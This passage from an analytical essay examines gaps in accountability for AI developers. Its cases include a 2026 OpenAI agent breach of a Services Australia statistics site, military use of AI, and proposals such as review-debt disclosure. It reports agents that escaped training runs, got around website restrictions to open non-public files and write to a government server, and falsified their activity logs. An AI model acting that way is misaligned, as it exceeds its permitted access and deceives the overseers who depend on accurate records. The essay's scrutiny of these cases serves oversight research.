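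OpenAI's defence in court gives this reading some support. According to National Law Review, the company has cited its technical report, the slowdown and its decision to hold back a model as evidence of responsible conduct. Restraint is more useful to a company that expects to be sued, because the company can later present it to a judge, whether or not that was the original motive.

The other reading is that OpenAI chose every consequence it faced. It decided what to publish beyond Hugging Face's own disclosure, which outsiders to let in, which dates they could examine, how long to pause and when to resume. Until the courts rule, this reading fits the penalties better, because no one outside the company has imposed any. The first reading fits the disclosures better, because without Hugging Face, METR, journalists and state investigators, the public would know much less about the breach and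 OpenAI would have had less reason to explain it.

Leaving the costs to OpenAI also left it to enforce its own new rules. Bonta alleges that on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff should have paused the run within half an hour if the alert was of the most serious kind and they could not rule it out as false. OpenAI could break that rule without penalty. If California wins its injunction, a judge could make a similar rule binding.

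## People and decisions that none of the seven reach

Accountability requires someone with a recognized right to judge, a standard to judge by, information about what happened, and a penalty that hurts and comes while it can still make a difference. If any of these is missing, an organization may never have to answer for what it did with advanced AI. Some of these gaps exist only because nobody has built an institution to close them. Others follow from the idea of accountability itself, and no institution that judges conduct after the event can close them.

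Grant and Keohane expected gaps in accountability to hurt the weak most. Each of the seven mechanisms empowers different people, but only if they already have some power, and poor countries and their citizens often have too little. Luck also affects which abuses come to public attention, so those are not necessarily the worst.

### An Australian portal and an American company

A foreigner harmed by an AI company usually has no recognized right to judge it, because she did not appoint its managers and may not be its customer. A 2026 breach in Australia shows how far her own government can act on her behalf.

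On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines requested data from a website where Services Australia publishes statistics. Services Australia administers Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The site refused some requests. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patients' records.

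OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its agents' behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, which it did by emailing a public inbox for reporting security flaws. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week before that email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

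On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. The committee was able to question OpenAI only because the company had reported the breach itself.

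Nobody disputed Australia's right to judge an intrusion into its own computers. Its difficulty was finding a penalty.

| Possible penalty | Obstacle |
|---|---|
| Prosecution | Prosecutors would have to prove what the company intended or knew |
| Damages | The agent saw only aggregate statistics and file names, so the government would struggle to prove a large loss |
| Fine from an AI regulator | Australia did not have one |
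| Refusing to buy OpenAI's products | Australia is a small market, and its government wants American AI companies to invest there |
| Public criticism | None, but it costs OpenAI little |

Prosecution is the most serious of these. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, pointed to the offence of unauthorized access to restricted data. But the agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to show intent on the part of the company, which had not told the agent to break in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. It is safer to say that the question is untested, since the same article reports that the police opened no investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime.

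Excluding OpenAI from Australia would also be a weaker threat than excluding it from the EU. If all of Australia's roughly 28 million people used ChatGPT every week, they would make up about 3 percent of its users.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and it will consider a new offence of failing to prevent AI systems from causing this kind of harm. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is liable for its associates' bribes unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. With a similar rule for AI, prosecutors would not have to prove intention, but the rule would come too late to cover the June breach. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) also points out that the review recommended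 only that officials consider a reporting duty.

Criticism did have some effect. By the October hearing, OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. A rich ally such as Australia can get a senior executive to cross the Pacific and apologize, but few of the more than 100 organizations worldwide that OpenAI has notified about incidents involving its agents could do the same.

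Better institutions could close most of this gap. Giving affected people a vote on what a company builds would work poorly, because nobody can say in advance who they will be. A right to complain about harm is more workable, because investigators can usually list the victims after a breach.

According to MacDonald (2018), in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance*, many development banks now have grievance procedures for people affected by their projects, after decades of pressure from campaigners. Coverage is very uneven, and some banks have weakened their safeguards again.

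### Military AI and the people it is used against

Foreigners whom a government harms with military AI have the least recourse. Just Security reports that the US military has used Anthropic's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran, but does not say what the model did. It may have summarized documents or helped choose targets, and an Iranian whose house was hit cannot find out which.

Nobody is required to hear her complaint, either. The Federal Tort Claims Act would not help her, and a 1942 law that lets the US military compensate foreigners applies only to damage outside combat. Her own government could protest, but Washington would treat the protest as coming from an enemy, and she cannot make her government take up her case. Even in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the company's limit on mass surveillance covered only Americans.

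On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. No AI system is known to have chosen the target, but the case gives an idea of what victims can expect when one does. American commanders defended the strike until *The New York Times* showed that the driver they had taken for a bomber worked for an American aid group. The Pentagon then admitted its mistake and offered the relatives payments, but it disciplined nobody. If an AI system had picked out the car, reporters would also have had to establish whether the fault lay in the model, the data or the officer who accepted the result.

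Governments could narrow this gap by investigating such strikes independently, publishing the findings and extending compensation to harm done in combat. They already accept the laws of war as a standard. But accountability also requires them to let others judge whether they have met it, and few governments will give that right to the citizens of a country they are fighting.

### Secret programmes and unreleased models

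The model that entered the Medicare site was unreleased. A company may use such a model internally for months to write code or run experiments. Customers cannot stop buying a model that is not for sale, and most outside graders cannot test it. Institutions can close this gap. California's rules on internal use and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are early attempts to do so.

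Giving outsiders access does not help if the company does not know what its agents did. By October OpenAI was spending more than 500,000 dollars a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour. The records may also be false. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that some agents being tested in July falsified their activity logs, and recommend that a separate monitoring system write the log.

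Ordinary companies that use AI have the same problem. In one 2026 survey that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, 82 percent of organizations had found AI agents running that nobody had approved. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, so the figure is rough.

Classified programmes are harder to hold to account. If an intelligence agency uses a model to decide whose messages to read, the people it selects never learn of it, and neither do voters or the press. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every decision to deploy a frontier system leave a record, and that governments classify the record's contents but never its existence. Outsiders could then count the decisions and see how many went ahead despite a warning.

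US intelligence agencies already publish how many foreigners abroad they target under one surveillance law, which was nearly 270,000 in 2023. Congress and the public can use the figure to notice a sudden increase, but the people targeted cannot learn from it that they are on the list. A secret programme will always answer mainly to superiors, supervisors and funders who have the right clearance. More institutions could help those insiders oversee it better, but they could not replace oversight by the public.

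### How fast to build

Suppose a developer halves the time between its model releases. It breaks no law, its customers are pleased and its share price rises. Someone who considers this reckless cannot cite any accepted limit that the developer has exceeded.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry was improving its models too fast, and Altman agreed. Others in the industry replied that companies should concentrate on sound engineering instead of slowing down. Amodei accepts that democracies' perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far they can slow down. A developer can therefore defend almost any speed by pointing to China or to the patients who might benefit from an earlier discovery.

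Accountability cannot supply the missing standard, because it means applying a standard that people already accept. A legislature, a treaty or an agreement among developers would have to set one, though it need not specify the right speed of development. Drug regulators decide which trials a company must complete before it sells a medicine, without deciding how quickly the company may develop it. An AI law could similarly list the reviews that a developer must finish on one model before it trains the next. Institutions could close this gap if governments can agree on the list.

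### An owner or a state that nobody can punish

Shareholders cannot remove a founder who holds most of the votes, as at Meta, but courts sometimes can. In November 2023 Changpeng Zhao, the founder and majority owner of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. He had to resign as chief executive but kept his shares. He served four months in prison, and Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

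Zhao's case suggests that an owner is beyond reach mainly when he has broken no law or has a friend in office. In the EU, bank supervisors can act against an owner who has broken no law. Anyone who wants to own 10 percent or more of a bank needs their approval, and they can suspend an owner's votes if his influence endangers the bank. A law that applied the same test to the owners of AI developers would close much of this gap. Officials could also use this power against an owner whose politics they disliked, so the owner would need a right to challenge them in court.

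A self-financed state is much harder to penalize. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006, but North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons. Some of its money comes from theft, including about $1.5 billion that the FBI says North Korea stole from a cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored the sanctions. If North Korea used AI agents to carry out the thefts, other governments could expose it and freeze whatever money they found, as they do now.

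The standard is clear and the judges exist, but they lack power over North Korea, and a better tribunal would not change that. North Korea does, however, need foreign chips to run AI on a large scale, so the countries that make and trade them could restrain it if they acted together. Denying it chips would be closer to a check or to coercion than to accountability.

### Harm that nobody can undo

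Accountability begins after someone has acted, and before then it can help only if people fear being held to account. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. If that happened, nobody would be left to hold anyone to account. After a lesser disaster, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, courts could still judge those responsible, but they could not undo the deaths.

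Fear of punishment is a weak protection here. Developers may not expect the disaster, or may expect that investigators could never trace it to them. Their fear of falling behind if they pause alone is more immediate. An executive who weighs that likely loss against an unlikely prosecution may well decide to continue.

The law can avoid part of the problem by punishing people for taking risks. Police arrest drunk drivers who have not hit anyone. A regulator could similarly fine a developer that ran dangerous agents without proper isolation, even if none had escaped. The developer would still be held to account after the conduct, but before any disaster. This works if risky conduct is visible and happens often enough for someone to catch it.

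Accountability cannot help when a single decision is both wrong and irreversible. For such decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues want either two people to agree in advance or nobody to make the decision. Requiring agreement in advance is a check rather than a form of accountability. The gap is inherent in accountability, so a government that relied on accountability alone would leave it open however well the seven mechanisms worked.

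### Third parties who act for the people harmed

When people cannot punish a power-wielder themselves, someone else may do it for them. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls this surrogate accountability. MacDonald explains that a surrogate may help set the standard, gather information on whether the power-wielder has met it, or impose the penalty. Surrogates are common where the people most entitled to an answer lack the information, power or access to demand one.

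California's lawsuit against OpenAI could work this way for Australians. An order that made OpenAI isolate its agents properly would protect websites in Canberra as much as those in Sacramento. In the Kabul case, *The New York Times* was a surrogate that could supply information but could not impose a penalty.

MacDonald objects that surrogates may not answer to the people they claim to represent, especially if those people never authorized them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answers to Californian voters and could settle for terms that do nothing for anyone abroad. A campaign group might use an Iranian family's loss to argue for a ban on military AI, when the family wants money and privacy. Grant and Keohane observe that few NGOs have clear procedures for answering to anyone beyond their donors and members.

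American class actions raise a similar problem, because a few claimants sue on behalf of thousands. A judge must approve any settlement as fair, and in claims for money the others can usually opt out. Nobody reviews a press campaign in this way. Surrogates would be easier to trust if they consulted the victims and disclosed their own funding. Even such surrogates would only supply a missing penalty, and the victims would gain no right of their own and still depend on someone else's willingness to help.

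Just Security's article proposes permanent surrogates, including oversight boards that are "answerable only to the public interest". Its model is Meta's Oversight Board, which has 21 members from every continent and makes rulings on individual posts that bind the company. A board for AI could hear complaints from people whom no court would hear. But Meta chose many of the first members, and the board now chooses new ones itself. Neither method lets users remove a member who neglects them, so in practice such a board may not answer to anyone in particular.

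### Three questions in public

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask every organization that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

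Each answer must name a person, a date and a number that outsiders can measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested, or state that there has been none. Kwon explained OpenAI's choice of a public inbox by saying that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation". Under this rule he would have had to say who decided to wait 30 days after the discovery, whether anyone objected, and who could have overruled the decision.

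For the third question, developers would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. Suppose building takes four months and a full review takes six, with one team reviewing the models in turn. The first review ends six months after the first model is ready, the second ends eight months after the second model is ready, and the team falls another two months behind with each new model. The paper calls this unfinished work review debt. It proposes that each developer announce in advance what it will finish before taking the next step. It does not treat any ratio between the two times as a safety limit, because the length of a review does not determine its quality.

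The main objection is that publication penalizes nobody. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a record makes an organization explain itself, but that this is accountability only if the explanation can have consequences. They expect every laboratory to express support and most to publish fluent statements that nobody can check. Their next stage is a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop certain training runs and releases, but a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They accept that lasting oversight will need legislation. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the outcome.

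Holding one named person accountable may also distort decisions. The paper cites surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. It therefore proposes judging the named person on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not on how the decision turned out. This is fairer, but a cautious executive could still learn to document a bad decision well.

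These questions would help most where information is missing, and they would give people a standard for judging pace. They are less useful to people in Iran or Australia, who are as free as anyone to ask them, because the company does not have to answer.

### When more accountability does harm

Adding accountability can make things worse. Grant and Keohane feared this would happen if criticism led the World Bank to give up useful dams. They concluded that the answer is better design, "not simply 'more accountability'". Such design takes account of the different ways to restrain power, the faults of existing mechanisms and the claims of the people harmed.

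The Medicare breach is a good test of that advice. OpenAI searched its own records at great expense and found the intrusion, which Australia had not noticed. If companies were fined for every incident they discovered, their cheapest policy would be to stop looking, but if they faced no penalty at all, they could wait as long as they liked before telling the victim.

An American aviation rule avoids both results. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a safety rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not punish the pilot. The regulator gives up some penalties but learns about mistakes it would otherwise never see. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

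Australia is considering a similar bargain, in which companies that report an AI incident in time would get some protection from penalties. The government has not yet said how long companies would have. If the limit were ten days, as it is for pilots, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia by 21 August to qualify. It wrote after that date, so it would not have been protected.
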